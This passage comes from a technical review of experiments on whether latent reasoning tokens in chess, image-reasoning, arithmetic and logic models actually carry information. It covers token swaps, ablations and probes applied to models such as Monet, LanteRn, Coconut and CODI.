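Kshirsagar also compared the model's weights before and after reinforcement learning. About 86% of the change, measured by squared size, was in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately, and 14% was in attention. The feed-forward parts contain about 81% of the weights he trained, so their share of the change was only slightly larger than their share of the weights. The difference was greater for one set of feed-forward matrices, the gates, which had 57% of the change and about 27% of the weights.

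Within each matrix, the change ran along only two or three main directions on average, out of a possible 32. It had little in common with the change that reinforcement learning made to the written-reasoning model (cosine similarity 0.034). These results don't show what the changed weights compute. He suggests copying the main directions into the earlier model to see whether it plays more legal moves.

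### Is it a scaffold?

Of the four invented models, the chess model looks most like Ornament, whose vectors never change and do nothing. The chess model doesn't seem to need its learned four-step pattern. Repeating the average vector four times disturbs the pattern, although the average still has a similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.85 with each of the original four vectors if their lengths are similar. Random vectors remove almost all of the pattern, and the model still played normally with them. Kshirsagar writes that reinforcement learning determines how much the network depends on an intact scaffold, but his results suggest that it didn't depend on one before or after that training.

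This isn't true of every model with interchangeable thoughts. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the cross-input swap that the chess study lacks. They tested RoT, a model trained to make its latent vectors match an image of a written solution. Its accuracy was 43% with its own vectors, 42% with another problem's and 43% with constant ones, but only 1% with random vectors of the same length or no vectors. Like Metronome, RoT needs vectors of the right kind, but they don't have to be specific to the problem.

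Wei and colleagues also tested DLR-SFT, which uses latent codes from a fixed set. As with the chess model, replacing them had little effect. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% even when they deleted the codes, but fell to 1% when they hid the question from the part of the model that produces the answer. Yet they recovered intermediate reasoning from those codes. A model can therefore leave latent tokens unused even when they contain plenty of information, so the small effect of replacing the chess model's thought vectors doesn't show that they are empty.

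It is still unclear whether the latent vectors carry information about the position, because Kshirsagar reports no probe, and the remaining deviations of 6 to 10% could encode whose turn it is or which king is in check. Swapping the vectors between boards would also help to rule out a backup mechanism. If the model used another board's vectors, its moves should shift towards ones that fit that board.

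The bigger gap is the text the model writes between its four thoughts and its move, in three sections on captures, threats and possible improvements. The model can work through the position in this text, with the full board still in the prompt. Kshirsagar's diagram of the experiment omits these sections and shows the move directly after the thoughts.

The failed third stage suggests that this text matters. When he also replaced the section on captures and trades, legality fell from 48% to 19%, even though the model now had six latent positions. Perhaps the thought vectors couldn't serve the same function as the written section. Training could also have gone wrong at that stage for some other reason, and one run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

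Either way, his interventions tested thought vectors in a model that could also use written reasoning. He could measure how much the model relied on that reasoning by scrambling the three written sections while leaving the thoughts and the board intact. A model that chose its move directly from its thoughts would provide a stricter test of the scratchpad claim, but the curriculum ended two stages before it would have produced one.

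## Do latent tokens in image-reasoning models depend on the image?

In most of the models researchers have tested, latent tokens depend only weakly on the image, and the models answer about as well with latent tokens from another picture. This is more surprising than the chess result, because the chess model's thought vectors never had a training target, while most image models learn to make their latent tokens match part of a picture.

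Suppose the question is what colour a woman's handbag is in a large photo of a crowded street. A typical training example adds a helper image, such as a close-up of the handbag. Before answering, the model produces a short series of latent tokens, and training pulls these towards vectors computed from the helper image. I'll call those target vectors the ideal latent tokens. Five models come up repeatedly, and they differ mainly in how their developers compute the targets:

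| Model | What its latent tokens learn to match |
|---|---|
| LVR | The patches around the handbag, taken from an encoding of the whole photo |
| LanteRn | The close-up, encoded separately |
| Mirage | A compressed encoding of the helper image |
| ILVR | Targets from a slowly updated copy of the model, for several blocks of latent tokens |
| Monet | Hidden states of a teacher model that has access to the helper image |

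Later training drops the target and rewards the answer, often through reinforcement learning. The full photo stays in the prompt throughout.

### How similar the latent tokens are

Li and colleagues tested Monet, LVR and Mirage and found that latent tokens were much more alike across questions than ordinary text and image tokens were. The similarity grew with each step. Within a single question, LVR's tokens became nearly identical by the second step and Monet's by the fifth, while Mirage's had little variety from the start. The comparison with ordinary tokens slightly exaggerates the difference, because two text tokens at the same position are usually different words. But the model's hidden state right after the question also varied a lot across questions, so information about the picture was available and mostly didn't reach the latent tokens.

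Viveiros and colleagues put numbers on this, using 300 questions from the dataset that supplied most of the training examples for LVR, LanteRn and Monet:

| Model | Similarity across questions, model's own latent tokens | Same, ideal latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| LanteRn | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 |

(Reinforcement learning changed the figures for LanteRn and Monet by 0.01 at most.)

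By the conversion used earlier, a similarity of 0.98 leaves deviations of about 14% of a vector's length, and 0.82 leaves about 42%, so "nearly identical" describes LanteRn better than ILVR or LVR. Monet is unusual because its targets are even more alike than its tokens. If a Monet model reproduced its targets perfectly, its tokens would still be almost fixed.

Viveiros and colleagues also checked whether the remaining variation depends on the image. For each question, they ranked the ideal latent tokens of all 300 questions by similarity to the tokens the model produced. If the model's tokens were constant, the right match (the ideal tokens for that question) would rank first for one question in 300. It ranked first for about 10 questions with LVR and 6 with Monet after reinforcement learning, but for one each with ILVR and LanteRn. The right match was in the top ten for 6 to 10% of questions,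 compared with 3.3% by chance. The latent tokens therefore carry some information about the image, but seldom enough to identify it.

Errors that build up as the model feeds its own vectors back explain only part of the mismatch between latent tokens and their ideal versions. In LVR, the similarity between the two was 0.48 for the first latent token and 0.43 for the seventh. Supplying ideal tokens for the first six steps raised the seventh back to 0.48. But the first token was already far from its ideal version before the model had fed anything back.

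### Replacing the latent tokens

Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet with a single vector, the same at every position and for every question. On V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photos, accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3%, which is one more correct answer. It fell by 1.0 point on HR-Bench-4K, which also uses high-resolution images, and by 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which covers everyday scenes. The model that Monet was built on scores only 76.4% on V\*, so Monet kept the benefit of its training even when its latent tokens no longer varied with the position or the question.

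Mirage showed the same pattern on route-planning puzzles. Replacing its latent tokens with a constant vector or pure noise, or adding noise to them, changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Near-zero values cut accuracy in the later version from 77.0% to 35.5%, but zeros can break a model for reasons unrelated to the tokens' content, as they did in chess.

Viveiros and colleagues ran a wider set of replacements on four models. These are the accuracies on V\*, in per cent:

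| Model | Own latent tokens | From another picture | Noise | Zeros | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63 | 61 | 60 | 65 | 46 |
| LVR | 80 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| LanteRn, before RL | 63 | 63 | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| LanteRn, after RL | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Monet, before RL | 75 | 77 | 76 | 77 | 78 |
| Monet, after RL | 82 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 78 |

For all six model versions, on each of the three benchmarks tested this way, at least one replacement did not do significantly worse than the model's own tokens. A benchmark with 191 questions is too small to reliably detect an advantage of two or three points, which Monet might have after reinforcement learning. But the result was the same on a benchmark with 3,000 questions. There, ILVR lost 2.9 points when zeros replaced its latent tokens and 2.2 points when the tokens were removed, both statistically significant, but it gained 1.3 points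 with tokens from an unrelated picture.

Before reinforcement learning, Monet also needed real latent tokens rather than noise in one test. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photos, it scored 70.2% with its own tokens, 69.8% with tokens from another picture, 41.7% with noise, and 33.1% with the tokens deleted. Like the invented model Metronome, it depended on its latent tokens but not on what they contained about the question. After reinforcement learning, no replacement changed its accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

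The replacement experiments don't show whether the tokens hold visual facts that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues' 30-question probe, described earlier, addresses this. Monet did worse with its latent tokens but no picture than models guessing from the question text. It got 77% when it also had the picture, so the questions were answerable. However, Monet had produced the tokens for a different question, and tokens that held only a handbag's colour wouldn't help it answer a question about the handbag's shape. Thirty questions are also too few to detect a small amount of information in the tokens.

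### Describing the detail in words

If the latent tokens contribute so little, a model might do better by writing down what it would otherwise "imagine". Li and colleagues tested this with a model called CapImagine. They had another model describe each helper image in Monet's training data, so that the handbag example includes a written description of the close-up. They then discarded examples with ambiguous questions or faulty reasoning, leaving 17,000 of 125,000. CapImagine starts from the same base model as Monet and took about as long to answer on V\*.

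| Model | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Monet, trained on the 17,000 examples | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | not reported |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |
| Fixed token instead of descriptions, 17,000 examples | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| Fixed token instead of descriptions, unfiltered data | 82.7 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 46.1 |

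CapImagine beats Monet by about 3 points on the first three benchmarks and by 8 on the last. It also leads by 6 points on questions about tables. The paper's introduction gives leads of 4.0 points on HR-Bench-8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which don't match its results table.

The descriptions account for less of this lead than the headline result suggests. The model in the fifth row uses one fixed token in place of each description and keeps the rest of the written reasoning. It scores 3.2 points lower on V\*, 0.9 and 1.3 points lower on two other benchmarks, and the same on HR-Bench-4K. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, filtering the data raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.5%, while the descriptions added only 1.3 points.

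The fixed-token model is more informative about Monet. When both were trained on the same 17,000 examples, it beat Monet by 2 to 3 points on all three benchmarks with scores for both. Monet's longer training procedure may need more data, but even on the unfiltered data the fixed token did about as well as Monet's latent tokens. These models are the visual counterpart of the pause-token controls for Coconut.

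Li and colleagues also had a language model rewrite CapImagine's descriptions so that they led to a wrong answer. Accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%, and they conclude that written imagination affects the answer far more than latent tokens do. The descriptions clearly do affect the answer, but the comparison is uneven because text written to mislead is a much harsher test than a constant vector. The closest equivalent would be a description of another picture, which they didn't try.

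### Hiding the handbag

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models learned from their training data to ignore their latent tokens. A close-up of the handbag adds nothing that isn't already in the photo, so a model can lower its loss just as well by using the photo. Consistent with this, even ideal latent tokens barely helped the finished models. After reinforcement learning, LanteRn scored 83% with either ideal tokens or its own. Monet scored 83% with its own tokens and 86% with ideal ones, but it also scored 85% when the tokens were replaced with zeros.

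They tested the explanation by retraining LanteRn in two ways. In one, the photo was intact. In the other, they masked the region that the question was about, while still computing the ideal latent tokens from the close-up. The model then had to get the handbag's colour from the latent tokens or guess it from the surroundings. They compared both with models trained on pause tokens:

| What the model gets at the latent positions | Photo intact | Region masked |
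|---|---|---|
| Ideal latent tokens | 79% | 75% |
| Tokens from another picture | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Pause tokens (trained with them) | 79% | 59% |

The model used its latent tokens when the region was masked. Replacing them with tokens from another picture lowered its score by 14 points, compared with 1 point when the photo was intact. So the architecture allows a model to read visual content from latent tokens. Even ideal tokens didn't quite make up for the missing region, probably because the encoding compresses the close-up into a few vectors.

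The experiment tests whether a model can use good latent tokens, but not whether it can produce them. A model can't produce a close-up of a handbag that is blacked out in its input, so the researchers had to supply the ideal tokens. Their puzzles with rotating shapes test both abilities, since the question contains all the information needed to work out the rotation. As described earlier, the model scored 86% on these puzzles with ideal tokens and 33% with its own, which is no better than the 34% scored by a model trained with pause tokens. The model's own tokens had a similarity of 0.98 across puzzles, just as they did on photos.

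### Tokens that vary but still go unused

Latent tokens with more varied content might be useful. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVH, a model designed to make its latent tokens as useful as possible. Half of its training targets summarise the whole image and its regions, and the other half come from the patches most relevant to the question. MVH's latent tokens had a similarity of 0.68 across questions, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet in the same study. MVH was also the most accurate of the latent models compared.

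The content of the latent tokens still had little effect on accuracy. Replacing them with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points across six versions of MVH, ILVR and Monet. When Guo and colleagues removed the image, MVH's accuracy was 22.8%. Restoring the latent tokens it had produced with the image raised accuracy to only 27.6%, compared with 84.5% when the image was present. This result comes from a small number of usable questions.

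They also swapped latent states between questions. The models then gave the donor question's answer 5.3 to 12.7% of the time, which they compare with a chance rate of 25%. A better baseline is how often a model would pick that answer without a swap. A model that gets about 68% of four-option questions right picks each wrong option about 11% of the time, so the swaps probably had no effect. MVH's tokens are like Echo's, which vary with the input but contribute nothing to the answer.

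In these models, a learned marker opens the latent block and another closes it. To find out what produces the gain from latent tokens, Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model solved with latent tokens but not without them, then kept the markers and deleted everything in between. With the markers alone, most versions of MVH and ILVR still solved 78 to 100% of those questions.

Zeroing the markers' embeddings lowered average accuracy by 59 points in MVH before reinforcement learning and by 65 points in the first training stage of ILVR, but barely affected Monet or the later stage of ILVR. On V\*, the affected models kept opening new latent blocks and rarely reached an answer. Replacing the markers with other special tokens split the models the same way, so the damage was not due only to the zeros. In the affected models, the markers seem to act like a soft prompt that switches the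 model into a different way of answering.

Making latent tokens resemble their targets more closely doesn't seem to improve accuracy. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five variants of LVR on the same data. The two variants that matched their visual targets best, with a similarity of about 0.77, scored 57% on V\*. The other three had similarities of 0.46 to 0.56 and scored 70 to 72%. Corrupting the latent tokens changed accuracy by at most about four points, and mostly raised it in the two lowest-scoring variants.

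Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.94 between similarity and accuracy, but it depends on those two weak variants, which also split the latent tokens into stages. Among the other three, accuracy rises slightly with similarity. It is safer to conclude only that a close match to the target doesn't guarantee a better answer. None of the variants relied much on its latent tokens, yet their accuracy differed by up to 15 points, so the extra training target must have changed the rest of the network.

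### A model that can't avoid its latent state

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, removed the alternative route altogether. Their model, CVRR, works like this:

1. The lower layers of an ordinary image model process the photo and the question together. By layer 21, the hidden states at the question's words contain much of what the model needs from the photo.
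2. One layer then updates those states three more times, and can attend to the photo each time.
3. The model discards everything computed at the image positions. The upper layers write the answer from the updated question states, with only image-free text information besides.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V\*, slightly above its base model's 79.6%. Replacing its final state with one from a different question lowered the score to 14.0%, and replacing it with noise lowered the score to 35.6%. Older methods, including LVR, Monet and UniVLR, scored at most 39.8% when Park and colleagues retrained them under the same restriction. That is close to a model's score on V\* without the image.

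They then swapped states between pairs of pictures that share a question but have different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. These two numbers add up to 100 because, once the image positions are gone, a swapped state gives the upper layers exactly what they would have received for the other picture, so the model has to give the same answer it gave for that picture. The swap confirms that the researchers closed every other route, but with those routes closed, no other result was possible.

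The repeated updates improve CVRR's accuracy on MMVP, where a model must answer correctly for both pictures in a pair. CVRR solved 52.7% of pairs with the updates and 22.7% without them. A retrained version that couldn't attend to the photo during the updates solved 18.0%.

CVRR is a different kind of model from the others, though, because it adds no latent positions between question and answer, and its state has one vector for every token of the question. It also isn't clearly better than ordinary training. The same base model, trained on the same data with normal access to the image and no repeated updates, scored 80.6% on V\* and 52.0% on MMVP pairs, which differs from CVRR's results by one question on V\* and one pair on MMVP.

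### Does the failure lie in the idea or the training?

Training is a better explanation than architecture for why these models ignore their latent tokens. With the same architecture, LanteRn ignored them when the photo was intact and used them when it wasn't. Li and colleagues take a similar view of the models they tested, and say that their "not yet" isn't a rejection of latent reasoning in general. Evidence from text models also supports this explanation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* reports that the accuracy of CoLaR, a text model, fell from 27% to 1% when its latent tokens came from an adversarial version of the question.

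It is less clear whether a model can learn to produce useful visual latent tokens by itself. The masking experiment avoided that problem, and the attempt with rotation puzzles failed. That attempt used one 3-billion-parameter model and 4,000 training examples, so a larger model or more data might succeed. But MVH is also evidence against the idea that better targets are enough, because its tokens varied with the input and the model still bypassed them.

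Some newer methods focus on the content of the tokens. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small text decoder alongside the model to reconstruct the next written reasoning step from each latent token. This should make the tokens informative, but the model can still use the image directly when it answers, so CoLT could have the same problem as MVH.

A convincing positive result would need a task where the intermediate image isn't already in the input image, as in the rotation puzzles, and a model that solves it with tokens it produced itself. Swapping in tokens from another puzzle should then produce that puzzle's answer, and the model should beat one trained with pause tokens. None of the models here has done this. CVRR comes closest, but it is sensitive to swaps by design, and it has not yet clearly outperformed a model that works directly from the input image.

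## Do latent tokens carry intermediate results in arithmetic and logic?

In small models that solve arithmetic problems, latent tokens carry intermediate results, and the models partly rely on them. Models of the same kind solve logic puzzles almost as well without their latent tokens. The evidence on models with several billion parameters is weaker, and two studies draw opposite conclusions from similar results.

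### Reading numbers out of latent positions

Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. How long do 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her? The solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, gave this problem to a latent reasoning model and translated the final-layer state at each latent position into its most likely tokens. These tokens included 30, 40 and 70.

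They then looked for complete solutions in GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. They recovered a correct solution for 71 to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, but only 24 to 36% of those the models answered incorrectly. These figures count the numbers in the question as available. They take this as a sign that models usually followed the expected steps when they answered correctly.

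We would expect this gap if the latent tokens served as a scratchpad, but part of it could come from differences in problem difficulty. A problem with two short steps is easier to solve than one with six, and its solution is easier to find among the decoded tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also accepted up to ten solutions per problem, with a median of five, which makes chance matches more likely.

Shen and colleagues decoded intermediate results from CODI. In 2025, Cywinski and colleagues and Peters and colleagues (in *Scratchpad Thinking*) followed up by measuring attention and copying internal states between runs. Aswal and colleagues summarise this work as arguing that each latent position stores operands and intermediate values for later positions to use. They consider the evidence mostly observational and limited to a single task.

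Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and CODI versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from thought vectors to a model's hidden states at the end of each written reasoning step. Mapping the vectors raised their cosine similarity to those states by 0.61. They conclude that thought vectors are compressed, faithful versions of the written steps.

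But hidden states tend to point in similar directions regardless of the problem. A map that always returned the average written-step state, whatever the thought vector, might also score well, so this average would be a better baseline than the unmapped vectors.

Another of their tests can't distinguish a scratchpad from a fixed scaffold. They trained a function to give a lower value at each successive latent step, and in 99% of cases the value fell at every step. They describe this as a structured descent towards the answer. A model that produced the same sequence of thought vectors for every problem would also pass, because the function can rely on the step number alone.

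### The same patterns without feedback

Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results more often from their pause-token model, which feeds nothing back, than from CODI. If intermediate results reached later steps through the thought vectors, we might expect to decode them from Coconut and CODI but not from the pause-token model.

In every model tested, the match between each latent position and the written step with the same number became much worse at later steps. This would not happen if the latent positions held one result each, in order.

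CODI's decoded tokens also alternated between intermediate results and formatting symbols. Coconut's showed a similar pattern, as did those of a GPT-2 model that had been trained only to write out its reasoning and was made to use latent positions for the test. A version of CODI built on Llama 3.2-1B did not show the alternation.

One of their other measurements does support the alternation in the GPT-2 version of CODI. For each latent position, they counted the directions in which a change to the vector most affects the model's error. The counts for positions one to six were 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13. Neighbouring positions therefore seem to have different roles, although the counts don't show what they are. The Llama version has no such pattern in these counts either.

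The pause-token model's layers can calculate 10 × 3 from the question, so decoding a 30 doesn't show that a thought vector carried it.

The evidence for parallel search has the same weakness. Hao and colleagues had proposed that Coconut explores several branches of a logic puzzle at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe theoretical work from 2025, by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues among others, showing that models with continuous thoughts can search a graph in this way. In the theory, one vector holds a mixture of all the nodes reached so far, which researchers call superposition. The theory doesn't establish whether trained models actually do this.

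Aswal and colleagues extended Hao and colleagues' single worked example to hundreds of puzzles. They stopped the model after $k$ latent positions and made it continue with the word "Every", which opens each rule in the puzzles. They added up the probabilities it gave to the categories $k$ links away from the starting point. In Coconut, the probability of categories on a path to the answer rose with each step, as expected if the model were searching. The pause-token model showed the same rise. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the stages of the curriculum, the probability instead started high and fell with depth.

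In the GPT-2 models, the pattern depended more on the curriculum than on the feedback. It also wasn't clearly superposition. A model that keeps several branches open should give substantial probability to wrong branches early on, but most of the probability was already on categories that lead to the answer. These results cover the first four steps, because only 26 puzzles were deep enough for a fifth.

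Attention to the latent positions isn't reliable evidence either. The ordinary GPT-2 model had never trained with latent positions, but when the researchers inserted some, it also directed a substantial share of its attention to them.

### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues deleted all the latent positions at test time. These are the accuracies before and after, in per cent:

| Model | Logic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Logic, Llama 3.2-1B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2-1B |
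|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | 41.9 | 96.8 | 53.3 |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut lost one correct answer out of 500. Its 19-point advantage over written reasoning in GPT-2 therefore doesn't depend on its latent positions at test time and must come from the weights.

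Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same result by ending the latent phase early. In their arithmetic example, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres, so the correct answer is 55 litres. The model answered 85 with zero or one latent token, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 with four or more. On the logic datasets, models could often give their usual answer with no latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the tasks may be too easy to need the extra computation, or that the benefit comes from the training.

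The number of layers may also matter. The puzzles need 3 to 6 deductions, and GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the model could in principle make all the deductions in one forward pass. Arithmetic problems have a similar number of steps, but a multiplication probably takes more layers than looking up which category contains another. Neither study tests this explanation.

The large losses on arithmetic overstate how much the thought vectors contribute. Coconut fell to 7.7%, less than half the roughly 17% scored by a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly, so part of the loss must come from putting Coconut in a situation it wasn't trained for.

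The pause-token model built on Llama shows even more clearly that a drop in accuracy after removing tokens doesn't mean the tokens held intermediate results. It lost 23 points without its tokens, slightly more than Coconut's 21, although its tokens are identical for every problem. CODI, by contrast, still scored 25.6% without its thoughts, well above a model trained to answer directly, so its training improved the rest of the network too.

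Removing the latent thoughts from the mixed-stage Coconut model improved its arithmetic score by 8 points, possibly because the model started writing out its reasoning. During training, 30% of its examples came from other stages of the curriculum, presumably including the first, in which the model writes every step and has no latent positions. Removing the latent positions recreates that format. This would move its scores towards those of written reasoning, which are 41.9% on arithmetic and 79.0% on logic puzzles, and the arithmetic score did rise while the logic score fell. If this explanation is right, the model's answers should also become longer after the removal.

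Aswal and colleagues couldn't trace this model's loss on the logic puzzles to any one part of its thoughts, and they suggest that the signal is spread across them. If the model had switched to written reasoning, there would be no such signal.

### What the arithmetic thoughts contain

Testing the content of the thoughts separately from their positions requires keeping the positions and changing only the content. Aswal and colleagues did this by removing or keeping each of the three parts of the thought vectors described earlier: the step average, the problem average and the remainder.

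In the GPT-2 models trained on arithmetic, replacing each latent token with the average for its step reduced accuracy more than any other replacement. Erasing the differences between the step averages reduced it the least. Removing the remainder reduced accuracy more than removing either of the other two parts, while keeping only the remainder had little effect. Noise about as large as the differences between steps did not reduce accuracy.

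This is the best evidence in these studies that thought vectors work as a scratchpad. In Carmen's puzzles, an intermediate result such as 30 is specific to both the problem and the step, so it belongs in the remainder. A fixed scaffold would be in the step averages, and removing those hurt the models' performance least.

Causal tracing supports the same conclusion. In every layer of the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, copying the internal states at all the latent positions did more to restore the first problem's answer than copying those at any other group of positions. In the pause-token model, the latent positions had this advantage only in the later layers.

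The difference between the models should appear in the lower layers, because a pause token enters the network with no information about the problem, while in Coconut the thought vector enters there. Copying Coconut's states at these layers is almost the same as a cross-input swap, and it moved the output towards the other problem's answer. Attention in the first layers also adds information from the question, but it does so in both models.

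Each latent position had only a small effect on its own, so the intermediate results seem to be spread over several positions or stored more than once. The measure is based on the model's word probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the model actually gave the other problem's answer.

The result doesn't hold for every model. In the Llama versions, copying all the latent positions worked well for CODI but had a negligible effect for Coconut and the pause-token model. Yet deleting those positions lowered Coconut's accuracy by 21 points, and replacing parts of its thought vectors also lowered it somewhat. One explanation is that this Llama version of Coconut needs thought vectors of the right kind but gets most of the problem's numbers from elsewhere. Hao and colleagues had already found that Coconut helped larger models less.

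The split also gives a rough measure of how close these models come to a fixed scaffold. The percentages below are the share of the variation in the GPT-2 models' thought vectors that comes from the step alone and repeats for every problem:

| Model | Same for every logic puzzle | Points lost without thoughts | Same for every arithmetic problem | Points lost without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
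| Coconut | 22.6% | 0.2 | 25.0% | 28.0 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 99.1% | 4.2 | 10.8% | −8.3 |
| CODI | 89.8% | 0.0 | 5.6% | 16.2 |

On logic puzzles, two of the three models are close to having a scaffold. CODI's vectors hardly depend on the puzzle and the model doesn't need them, as in the invented model Ornament. Coconut doesn't need its vectors either, but they vary a lot with the puzzle, so it is more like Echo. On arithmetic, at least three quarters of the variation in the vectors depends on the problem in all three models.

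The same training method can therefore produce a near-fixed pattern on one task and varied vectors on another. The amount of variation doesn't reveal whether a model uses its thoughts, because Coconut has about the same share on both tasks and needs its thoughts only for one. (As with LatentChem, these shares also depend on how different the steps are from one another.)

On the logic puzzles, the thought vectors of Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model also barely changed after the first step. Copying the previous vector was the best way to predict the next one. A search that moves one link further with each thought should change the vectors more. On arithmetic, copying worked badly for Coconut and CODI, and a small neural network predicted the next vector better. In the Llama models, this difference between the tasks mostly disappeared, and Coconut's thoughts were nearly static on arithmetic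 too.

### Is use a matter of degree?

Aswal and colleagues base their claim that use is a matter of degree on a few influential directions within each thought vector, which they find with gradients. For thought $h_{i,t}$ on problem $i$ at step $t$, the gradient of the model's error points in the direction in which a small change would raise the error fastest. They collect the gradients from many problems and keep the smallest set of directions $B_t$ that captures 95% of their total squared size. They then rescale the part of the thought vector that lies along those directions:

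$$h_{i,t} \leftarrow h_{i,t} + (\alpha - 1)\, B_t B_t^\top h_{i,t}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes that part, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and $\alpha = 100$ makes it a hundred times as large. The control applies the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions lowered the accuracy of every GPT-2 model, while deleting random directions had no effect. For Coconut, about 127 of the 768 directions were sensitive, and they contained about 37% of the vector's length. The same number of random directions would contain about 41% on average, so the amount deleted doesn't explain the difference. Deletion removes both the shared and the problem-specific parts of the vector, so unlike mean substitution, it doesn't show which part the model needed.

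On logic puzzles, deleting the sensitive directions had no effect. The evidence for graded use there is that amplifying them flipped more answers than amplifying random directions, in both Coconut and the pause-token model. This evidence is stronger for Coconut, because its 12 or so sensitive directions contain only 2.6% of the vector's length, compared with about 12% for the same number of random directions. Amplifying random directions therefore changed the vector more but flipped fewer answers. In the pause-token model, the sensitive directions contain 35% of the length and random ones about 15%, so amplifying the sensitive directions may have flipped more answers because it changed the vector more.

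Even for Coconut, such strong amplification shows only that the latent positions can influence the answer, not that they do so on an ordinary puzzle. A second result is more relevant because it involves no amplification. Copying only what attention contributed at the latent positions, rather than the whole internal state, had a small but non-zero effect on logic puzzles.

The idea that models rely on latent tokens to varying degrees fits the arithmetic results well, where models lose 5 to 28 points without their latent positions. On logic puzzles, a small influence that doesn't change accuracy is, for most practical purposes, the same as bypassing the latent tokens.

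### Swaps and edits in larger models

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluded that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders. They worked with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with five latent tokens, and exchanged the latent tokens of different questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they exchanged written reasoning in the same way:

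| Model | Written reasoning, accuracy | Answers changed | Coconut, accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

Coconut's accuracy barely changed after the swaps, so these models weren't getting their answers from the content of their latent tokens. The swaps changed 8 to 23% of the answers, but nearly as many changed for the better as for the worse, as would be expected from a small random disturbance.

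The contrast with written reasoning is partly to be expected, because a written explanation may end by naming an option, and a model that receives another question's explanation will often repeat that option. MMLU is also poorly suited to finding intermediate results, because many of its questions test recall. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the swap on arithmetic, so their finding is compatible with the arithmetic results in GPT-2.

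They also tried to steer the models towards a cheerful personality. They used a linear probe to find the direction in the hidden states for this trait, then pushed either the written reasoning or the latent tokens along it. Steering the written reasoning raised the share of cheerful answers from 8% to 94% in Qwen and from 22% to 75% in Falcon. Steering the latent tokens changed the share by less than 5 percentage points in all four models. This suggests the latent tokens have little influence on tone, but it is little evidence of whether they hold the results of a calculation.

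Their second argument is that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions rearranged so that option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of Coconut's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training.

A similar experiment used HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several sources. Each training question came with a passage that was closely related to the correct answer but didn't state it. The model trained this way scored nearly 100% when a test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

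These tests show that Coconut training doesn't protect a model from misleading data. We can't tell from them whether latent tokens make the problem worse, because they include no model trained on the same data with written reasoning or with no reasoning. Any model would probably learn to follow a hint that is always right.

Zhang and colleagues report that shortcut errors on HotpotQA rose from 20% after the first pass through the data to nearly 100% after the second, when latent tokens first appeared. But by then the model had also seen every misleading example twice. Comparing this model with one that wrote out its reasoning in both passes would show how much of the rise comes from the latent tokens.

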